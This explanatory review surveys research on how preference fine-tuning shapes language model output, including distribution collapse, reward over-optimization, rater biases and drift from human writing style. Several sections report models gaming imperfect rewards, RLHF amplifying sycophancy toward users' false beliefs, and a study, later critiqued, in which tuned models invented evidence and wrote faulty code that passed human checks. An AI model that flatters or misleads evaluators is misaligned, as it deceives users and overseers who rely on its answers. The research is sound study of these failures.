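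Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion and the only possible answers are coffee and tea. If 60% of raters prefer tea but the reference model's answer is coffee 90% of the time, the tuned model's answer at β = 1 is still coffee 86% of the time. Starting from 99%, tuning would reduce coffee only to 98.5%. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty, but a model that started at 90% coffee would then answer tea about 86% of the time, far more often than the raters' 60%. Some value in between would give exactly 60% for this prompt, but not for one with a different starting point.

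As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), which means 60% tea and 40% coffee regardless of the reference model's probabilities. They intend this for matters of opinion. If applied to the 2006 question, it would raise the probability of "Clinton" from 5% to 7%.

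Their first version produced unreadable text. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Without the reference model, every string of tokens became a candidate answer, and nearly all of them are nonsense that the reward model was never trained to score. The failure suggests that a tuned model's fluency depends heavily on staying close to a model trained on human text.

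The final version uses the entropy bonus for answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Compared with ordinary RLHF, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, and its text was readable. These figures may be weaker evidence about the model's opinions than they appear, because the measure compares the probabilities of two particular answers, and any one long answer has a tiny probability. A model could give one long argument for tea a very low probability and still often recommend tea in other words.

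### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so it was using the instruction only to pick the likelier option. When told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. Its answers varied even less on the other five distributions that called for more than one answer.

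The same model could describe such distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and requested shares, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Across five distributions, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call. It fell to 0.03 when the model wrote a list of 20 draws in a single call or stated the probabilities. The lists weren't really random, since they were in almost the same order every time.

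Raising the temperature wouldn't have helped much. GPT-4o gave A such a high probability that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

Base models were better at this, though not good. Average error rose from the base to the instruction-tuned version of each model: from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could have distorted the comparison. So Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and added instruction tuning's weight changes to the Qwen2.5 base model a quarter at a time. The error still rose steadily, from 0.20 to 0.46.

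Preference fine-tuning can't be the only cause. In OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, so SFT added nearly as much error as DPO. The Mistral model's error also rose a lot, even though its developer describes training it with SFT and no RLHF. More training doesn't necessarily cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than its base model.

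The reweighting formula doesn't predict this collapse by itself. If raters liked A and B equally, tuning should leave their ratio unchanged. But a rater who sees one "A" can't tell whether the model would have said "B" three times in ten, so ordinary comparisons don't reward the right proportions. A small accidental difference in reward could then grow exponentially. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together, so that the score can reflect the proportions.

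The effect also appears when models stand in for survey respondents. Given a description of a person and an opinion question, GPT-4o returned the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the person-question pairs. Pooling the simulated individuals' answers to estimate the distribution of public opinion gave an error of 0.46, while asking GPT-4o to estimate the distribution directly gave an error of 0.22. Newer models varied widely on the sampling task. When asked for a 70–30 split in favor of A, GPT-5.4 answered A 77% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered A every time.

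### Over-optimization and other departures from the formula

In practice r(x) is an estimate, and the exponential magnifies its errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 3 to "Bush!!!", which the reference model writes once in a thousand replies. That reply would make up 8% of the tuned model's replies at β = 0.5, and 85% at β = 0.25. A reward model can be accurate on average and still make such errors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, optimization tends to concentrate on answers whose rewards are too high.

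Researchers call the result over-optimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by treating a large reward model's scores as the "true" reward, because human ratings are expensive to collect. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The true reward first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

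DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO's results follow a similar curve, with GPT-4 judging quality.

The amount of preference data limits how far it is worth moving a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

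√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the reference model that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A model that has moved too far may therefore have habits that are neither common in human writing nor what raters wanted.

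Training may also fail to reach the ideal distribution. It minimizes the KL divergence from the tuned model to the target, the direction that penalizes omissions only slightly. If the network can't represent the target exactly, it may concentrate on a few high-reward answers and drop the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a smaller β makes this more likely when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid.

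The KL penalty often matters less than the formula implies. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. Models trained with and without it had about the same true reward at a given distance from the starting point, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Some recent recipes for training reasoning have no explicit KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Without the penalty, the theoretical optimum is again a model that gives only the highest-scoring answers, and how much of the original variety survives depends largely on when developers stop training.

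## What raters reward, and whether it is human likeness

Whether preference fine-tuning makes text more human-like depends on what raters choose, because the formula for the ideal tuned model works with any reward. Most of the preferences that researchers have found in raters are weak, but training can make them much stronger in the model's output.

### Words that chatbots overuse

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became much more common in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether preference fine-tuning was responsible. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and gave the first half of each to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. One was the base model, and the other was the Instruct version, whose further training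 included DPO. Each version continued every abstract, which produced two collections of more than two million words on the same topics.

Some words were dramatically more common in the Instruct model's text:

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
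| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The largest percentages come from words that occur only once or twice in the base model's text. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept using the word. But the overall pattern is solid. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves, so post-training took the model past human usage for these words.

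This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the Instruct model had also been through instruction tuning, safety training and training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of particular words. But the example answers in SFT have their own vocabulary, so they are an obvious possible cause.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters like these words. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many overused words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then made 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of similar length. They left out versions with words such as "realm" that raters might recognize as a sign of AI. Because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400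 people there, 90% of them from Africa. Each person was to judge 20 pairs.

Participants chose the version rich in overused words in 52.4% of the 4,039 choices that Juzek and Ward kept. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly because they missed instructions hidden in the texts to click a particular button. They describe this exclusion rate as normal for such studies, but it is high.

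The result is also less certain than it looks. A simple test shows a clear difference from 50%, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent. They came from about 200 people judging the same 30 pairs. A regression that allows for differences between people and pairs also gives 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50%. The paper reports the regression result as highly significant, but that test compares it with 0%, not 50%.

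If the preference is real, tuning could turn it into a habit that readers notice, even though raters wouldn't notice the preference in themselves. A choice rate of 52.4% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the preferred version by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. If the SFT model wrote the two versions equally often, the tuned model would write the one rich in overused words 72% of the time.

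The factor of 2.6 is far too small to explain why "nuanced" became 84 times as common. It applies to a whole abstract full of such words, so the effect on any one of them should be smaller. Raters also didn't seem to like "nuanced". The high-scoring version won only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained the word, compared with 54.5% of the other pairs, perhaps because the word stood out.

It is unclear why raters would like such words. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take the words as a sign of quality. Follow-up work hasn't supported another theory, that the words are more common in the raters' own English, which would mean the model is copying a human dialect.

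### A taste for familiar text

People tend to judge familiar, easy-to-read text as better and more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives preference data a "typicality bias", meaning that when two answers are equally good, raters favor the one to which a base model assigns higher probability.

They measured it with HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then calculated each answer's average log probability per token under a large base model. When one answer's average was a standard deviation higher than the other's, its odds of being rated more helpful were multiplied by 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with another, which means it would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

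Answers with equal correctness scores can still differ in how well they are written. A clear, grammatical answer is usually both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of this bias may be a preference for good writing. A second test, on four preference datasets, provides weaker evidence. Base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, but these pairs weren't matched for correctness, and some of the preferences came from AI.

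To see what such a bias would do, suppose that the reward is an answer's real quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α log q₀(x). The ideal tuned model is then

q(x) = q₀(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x)/β) / Z

Among equally good answers, tuning raises each probability to a power above one and rescales, exactly as lowering the temperature does. If α is twice β, the power is three, and the shares of the four replies about 2006 go from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to about 80, 17, 2 and 0.1%. This assumes that raters see all four replies as equally good, even the false one, "Clinton", which nearly disappears because it was rare before tuning.

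The earlier example with β = 0.5 gave almost the same shares for the top two replies, 81% and 18%, even though its raters disliked errors and hedges and had no preference for familiarity. So when a tuned model stops repeating a rare mistake, this doesn't prove that raters spotted it.

The size of the power in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 and 0.65 with their two base models, which at β = 0.1 would mean a power of about seven. But they estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so the same bias gives a power of only about 1.03. Typicality bias could therefore narrow one-word answers severely and hardly affect essays, unless β is very small. More preference data wouldn't remove the bias because, as Skobelev and colleagues point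 out, even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, but it gives five different jokes when asked for five at once with their probabilities. In creative writing, this method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Much of the variety therefore remains after post-training. Similarly, GPT-4o could list a set of random draws that it couldn't produce one at a time.

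Familiar text is not necessarily human-like. People's writing contains mildly surprising words, and raters who mark these down will favor prose that is more predictable than what people write. A preference for familiar text also can't explain the increased use of "nuanced", because the base model used the word less than once in a million words. The increase would have to come from some other preference, or from example answers that used the word often.

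### Length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that critics often complain about in chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. The jargon version of an answer about the benefits of exercise included the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". People compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature, as did four reward models and three AI judges, which are chatbots that developers ask to pick the better answer.

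People and reward models both preferred answers with lists. Their preferences differed most on jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favored much more than people did. For each of these, the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. On sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having the feature and being chosen was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and moderately positive for reward models (+0.36).

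The reward models seem to have exaggerated patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%. If a reward model learned exactly these preferences, and those for overused words and familiar text, the ideal tuned model would multiply the odds as follows:

| Preferred feature | Choice rate | Reward gap | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
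|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused words | 52.4% | 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Familiar text (one standard deviation) | 58.7% | 0.35 | 2.0 | 33 |
| Lists | 65.5% | 0.64 | 3.6 | about 600 |

The figures for jargon and lists probably reflect several causes, since answers with these features may also have been better in other ways. People favored jargon less when the two answers differed in little else, so raters of the original data may have been rewarding expertise that came with technical terms. A reward model can't easily separate expertise from jargon if they usually occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost, but this only reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

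Preferences from AI judges bring further biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, reports that AI judges favor longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and whichever answer comes first. A model trained on such judgments may learn preferences that few people have.

Sycophancy is the bias with the most developed theory. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that ideal tuning makes it more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r(x)/β) than the correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few highly rewarded answers can outweigh many poorly rewarded ones.

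Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time. Corrections get a reward of 0, while 95% of the agreeing answers get −0.5 and the other 5% are charming enough to get 3. On average, raters prefer corrections. At β = 5, tuning reduces agreement slightly, to 49%. Lowering β strengthens the tuning and raises agreement to 61% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only a lightly tuned model, would wrongly expect strong tuning to reduce agreement.

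Shapira and colleagues then looked for this problem in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

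The raters behind these rewards may have found agreement kinder, or they may have shared the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the problem of shared mistakes should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, as when a company trains a model on its users' feedback, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

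Raters can reward accuracy only where they can check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when checking is hard. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it.

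After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, depending on the setup, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterward. The tuned model sometimes invented evidence from the story. In the programming task, the tuned model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, and its code was harder to read.

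*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the story results. They went through the original code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it had no way to recognize a correct answer. The model in training was given only the opening, which for 86% to 88% of the questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so it could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right.

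Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with the full text and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. In this rerun, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other version of the story task or repeat the part of the study with human judges. The programming task had the same problem, though less severely, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

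According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information realistic, because human raters often lack the full facts too. The original experiment doesn't show that RLHF normally makes models misleading, but it does suggest that when neither the model nor the rater can find the truth, RLHF can teach the model to give answers that look more plausible to a reader without being more accurate.

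### Whether people prefer human-sounding wording

None of these biases is itself a preference for human likeness. Cheng and colleagues tested for such a preference directly with their "he said" versus "it said" measure of tone, on which "Hello!" scores as human-like and computer code does not. In all five of their preference datasets, the preferred answers had a less human tone on average.

The differences were small. The largest, about 4%, was in a dataset with many questions about politics and values, where people may not want a chatbot to sound as if it has its own opinions. The difference for greetings was slightly in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. One user who asked a model how old it was rejected the answer "i am 30 years old" and preferred a reply saying that the speaker was an AI without a physical form.

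People may choose less human answers for reasons other than tone. In one standard set of mathematical solutions, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so anyone who picks the right answers will also seem to dislike "I". Cheng and colleagues tested tone more directly by asking people to compare a Llama 3 model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a version they had trained to sound less human. People preferred the less human version on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some called the original "friendly" and "personable". Others liked the less human version for getting to the point, and one person wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry".

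A control experiment in the same paper matters more for the common explanation. Cheng and colleagues also trained the Llama model with DPO on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and it still came to sound less human. The experiment used only one small model, which had already been through post-training, but it is direct evidence that training on ordinary preferences can make a model sound less human.

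Another of their findings seems to point the other way. Chatbot answers were less human in tone than people's answers to the same prompts, but more human in tone than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that post-training, rather than pretraining on the web, gives chatbots their human-like tone. But most web pages aren't replies to anybody, so the conversational setting could explain the difference. SFT might also add a friendly tone that preference fine-tuning then reduces.

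This evidence supports the second claim in the common explanation better than the third. Preference fine-tuning seems to move outputs toward what raters find plausible, and toward formatting and vocabulary that they may barely notice. There is little sign that this makes the outputs more human-like, and it seems to make their tone and vocabulary less so.

Even among one-line answers, the one raters prefer may not be the one that sounds most human. Cheng and colleagues give three possible replies to a question about the capital of Malawi. "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" is plausible, and most raters would probably choose it. "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" sounds more like a person. They class "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" as the most human in tone, though hardly anyone would answer a friend that way.

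## Which training stage moves writing away from human writing

If training on raters' choices magnifies small preferences, a finished model should write differently from both people and its own base model. Researchers can check this by giving a model the opening of a human text and comparing its continuation with what the author wrote next.

An early large comparison of this kind used six models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. Four were versions of Meta's Llama 3, in two sizes, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model (one that has been through SFT and usually preference fine-tuning). The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, were instruction-tuned models from OpenAI. Each model received roughly the first 500 words of a text and wrote about 500 more. The texts included academic articles, news stories, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and scripts. For each of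 more than 8,000 texts, a program counted 66 features of grammar and wording in the human continuation and the six model continuations.

The Llama base models used most features about as often as people did. The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "clutching the letter" in "She crossed the room, clutching the letter", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "robustness", which made their prose dense. The two OpenAI models used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people, and some obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The larger models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

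Even the base models didn't write exactly like people. A simple classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could distinguish their text from human text only about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. But a more flexible classifier that also used combinations of features did considerably better on the base models. The base models seem to match how often people use each feature better than which features people use together.

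The comparison also has a weakness that recurs in later work: some of the difference between base and tuned models could come from the prompt. The tuned models got an instruction to continue the text in the same style, while the base models got only the text. Researchers can't easily drop the instruction, because a tuned model given only the text may try to summarize it or answer the questions in it.

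### Results from 2025 and 2026

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test with 16 models on a corpus of contemporary British English. They combined the features into six scales, one of which runs from involved, conversational writing to writing that mainly conveys information. They also measured how much the second part of each human text differed from the first, since a human author's style can also change within a text.

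The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing. Its average shift was about as large as the shift within the human texts. Another base model, OpenAI's old davinci-002, also came close. Most of the other models drifted toward informational writing and toward spelling out references that people would leave to the situation. Newer and larger models weren't reliably closer to human writing.

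Training on web text written by older models is unlikely to be the main reason that tuned models write differently. Milička and colleagues believe that davinci-002 was the last OpenAI model of its kind to avoid such text. But Llama 3.1's base model, which is newer and may well have seen it, still did best.

The same benchmark shows that the prompt can greatly affect a model's style. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction and with the long set of standing instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. With the long version, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short one. Temperature usually had little effect on style, though GPT-3.5 Turbo in text-completion mode did very well at temperature 1 and was nearly the worst at temperature 0.

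Giving a model 500 words to imitate may make its writing look more human than it otherwise would, because the model can copy their style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* instead describes a situation, such as the people in a conversation and their topic, and asks for a suitable text. Its seven instruction-tuned models, which include Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, wrote news, fiction, academic introductions, how-to articles and conversation. In every case the model's text was further from human text than one human sample was from another. Conversation was especially difficult. The models still overused participial clauses and nouns made from verbs almost everywhere. They also varied less from one text to the next than people did, except in conversation, where they varied more. Few-shot prompting, which adds examples by human writers to the prompt, usually helped only a little.

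Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. Earlier work had done the same with base models from 2023, which allows a comparison across time. The researchers parsed all the paragraphs with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured how evenly each writer used the grammar's constructions.

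The human articles from 2023 and 2025 were about equally varied, and they used a wider variety of sentence constructions than any model did. The tuned models used less variety than the older base models. However, the 2023 base models used a wider variety of word types (grammatical categories, such as verbs that take a certain kind of object) than the journalists did. The newer models used a much narrower variety.

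Sentence length changed just as clearly. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, and the base models' share was slightly higher. For the tuned models, the share was between 1% and 4%. These models also avoided names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone, although news stories usually include quotes. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements made the newer models less likely to include specifics.

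This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two generations differ in too many other ways. The newer models were trained on different text, and some were much larger. They also received a detailed prompt that asked for a single paragraph of two or three sentences, which might lead any writer to use long sentences.

### A Turing test with a program as judge

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a classifier instead of a human judge. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each imitating a particular user. The researchers then trained the classifier to distinguish these replies from real ones. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

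In the standard version, the prompt included a description of the user's interests and style. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. It was least accurate on base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters sounded no more human than one with 8 billion.

Models can pass as human in a conversation with a person, but this test is harder. The classifier trains on thousands of labeled replies and can detect small differences in word length or emotional tone that no reader would notice.

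Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt made the generated replies more human, lowering the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10 points, while describing the user didn't make the replies more human. With the best settings, the classifier's accuracy on the base models' replies was mostly between 75% and 85%.

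The replies that sounded more human were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. To test whether a model could do both, Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies to the same post. They picked the reply closest in meaning to the real one and, separately, the reply most likely to pass as human. The two picks were the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A model can therefore get better at sounding like a person on social media without getting better at predicting what that person would say.

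### Following one model through SFT, DPO and RLVR

The comparisons so far treat post-training as a single step. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the stages using OLMo 32B, whose intermediate versions are public. They cut off short stories at four points and had the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions each write five continuations. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest came from a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish.

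One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. A human writer may stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. Li and colleagues used a program to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story scores zero if the distances are all equal, however large they are.

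On the *New Yorker* stories, human continuations averaged about 0.105. The base model was 8.0% below this, the SFT model 15.1% below, and the DPO and RLVR models 22.2% below. The final model's steps between topics were more alike than the human ones, but they were slightly larger on average, so it didn't move more slowly.

The researchers measured style in a similar way, with a program designed to ignore content:

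| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | reference | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The models' style moved further from human style at SFT and again at DPO, while RLVR changed little. But variety across stories moved closer to the human level at SFT. The base model's continuations varied six times as much as the human ones, the SFT model's nearly as much, and the DPO model's only half as much.

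By the end of training, the model also hardly adjusted its style to the story it was continuing. The human *New Yorker* and amateur stories were up to 0.61 apart in style, while the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart between any two sources. The *New Yorker* style was lost the most because it was furthest from the style the model used for everything.

The step from base to SFT changes both the training and the prompt format. The base model received only the story so far, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. Li and colleagues say this step should be read as the combined effect of the new format and the training. The format stays the same from SFT to DPO, so the evidence about DPO is cleaner than the evidence about SFT. In three other model families, the evenness of topic jumps also differed in the same direction between the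 base and instruction-tuned versions, but those comparisons can't show which stage was responsible.

It isn't known whether readers notice any of this. The study had no human readers, and an even pace isn't always a fault.

### How predictable each stage's stories are

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) avoided the change of prompt format by giving every version of two 7-billion-parameter models the same bare prompt, a story idea followed by the word "Response". The models were OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which is the Mistral-7B base model further trained with SFT and then DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten ideas.

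The researchers measured each story's predictability by the average loss per token of a base model from the other family, with lower loss meaning a more predictable story. For Zephyr's stories, the loss fell 24.9% from the base stage to SFT, from 2.105 to 1.581 nats. In terms of perplexity, this is like going from about eight equally likely options for each token to about five. After DPO, the loss was 24.0% below the base level, so DPO didn't make the stories any more predictable. For OLMo-2's stories, the loss was 9.2% below the base level after SFT and 7.0% below it after DPO.

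The result changes when predictability is measured with models from the same family as the one that wrote the stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how predictable each story was to a family's finished model and to its base model. Relative to the base model, the finished model predicted the SFT stories better than the base stories, and the DPO stories better still. DPO apparently gave each family habits that made its stories more predictable to its own finished model but not to a model outside the family.

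The method itself produces part of this effect, because a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. OLMo-2 gives better evidence because the models that scored its SFT and DPO stories did not write them. The DPO stories still scored as clearly more familiar than the SFT stories.

The study shows that training makes models' stories more predictable, but it included no human stories, so it doesn't show how far the models' stories are from them. It also found no clear sign that training makes a model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. If it did, feedback from AI judges could make each new generation of models more predictable than the last.

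### Elias in the lighthouse

When people ask a chatbot for a story without specifying a subject, the story often includes a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used requests such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara; seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian; and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

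An obvious explanation is that the models copy what is common in their training text. Hamilton and Mimno could test this because OLMo 3's training data is public. They used a classifier to pick out the fiction and counted how often the words appeared per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
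| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" was about 600 times as common in the generated stories as in the pretraining fiction, and 46 times as common as in the post-training fiction. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words, so a model that reproduced those stories in proportion would use at least one of the words in about 4% of its stories.

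This is evidence against simple copying, but perhaps weaker evidence than it first appears. A model that predicts text well adapts to the prompt, and most of the post-training stories answered requests quite unlike "Write a story". Many were fan fiction about characters from games, cartoons and Japanese media. A fair comparison would use stories written for equally vague requests, where lighthouses may be more common. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories clustered in the more generic fiction but didn't dominate any topic there.

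Preference fine-tuning could produce the unexplained increase. Among the stories in the SFT data, 3.0% contained one of the words, compared with 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Raising the share from 3.9% to 88.3% multiplies the odds by nearly 190. Under the formula for ideal tuning with β = 0.1, this requires a reward gap of only 0.52, which corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons. A moderate preference would therefore be enough, although nobody has measured whether raters prefer stories that mention lighthouses.

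Comparing the accepted and rejected answers in the DPO pairs might be a more direct test. If preference fine-tuning created the habit, the words should be more common in the accepted answers, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't count them in the rejected ones. They also collected stories only from finished models, so it is unclear at which stage the name Elias becomes so common. They guess that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

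Banning the words doesn't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gathered 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. When they banned the usual names, the models settled on new favorites, and fewer than half as many of the names were ones real people have. Having the model propose several sets of names, then favoring those it had used least, reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, so the model could still produce other names, as with the jokes about coffee.

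### Does SFT or preference fine-tuning do more of the narrowing?

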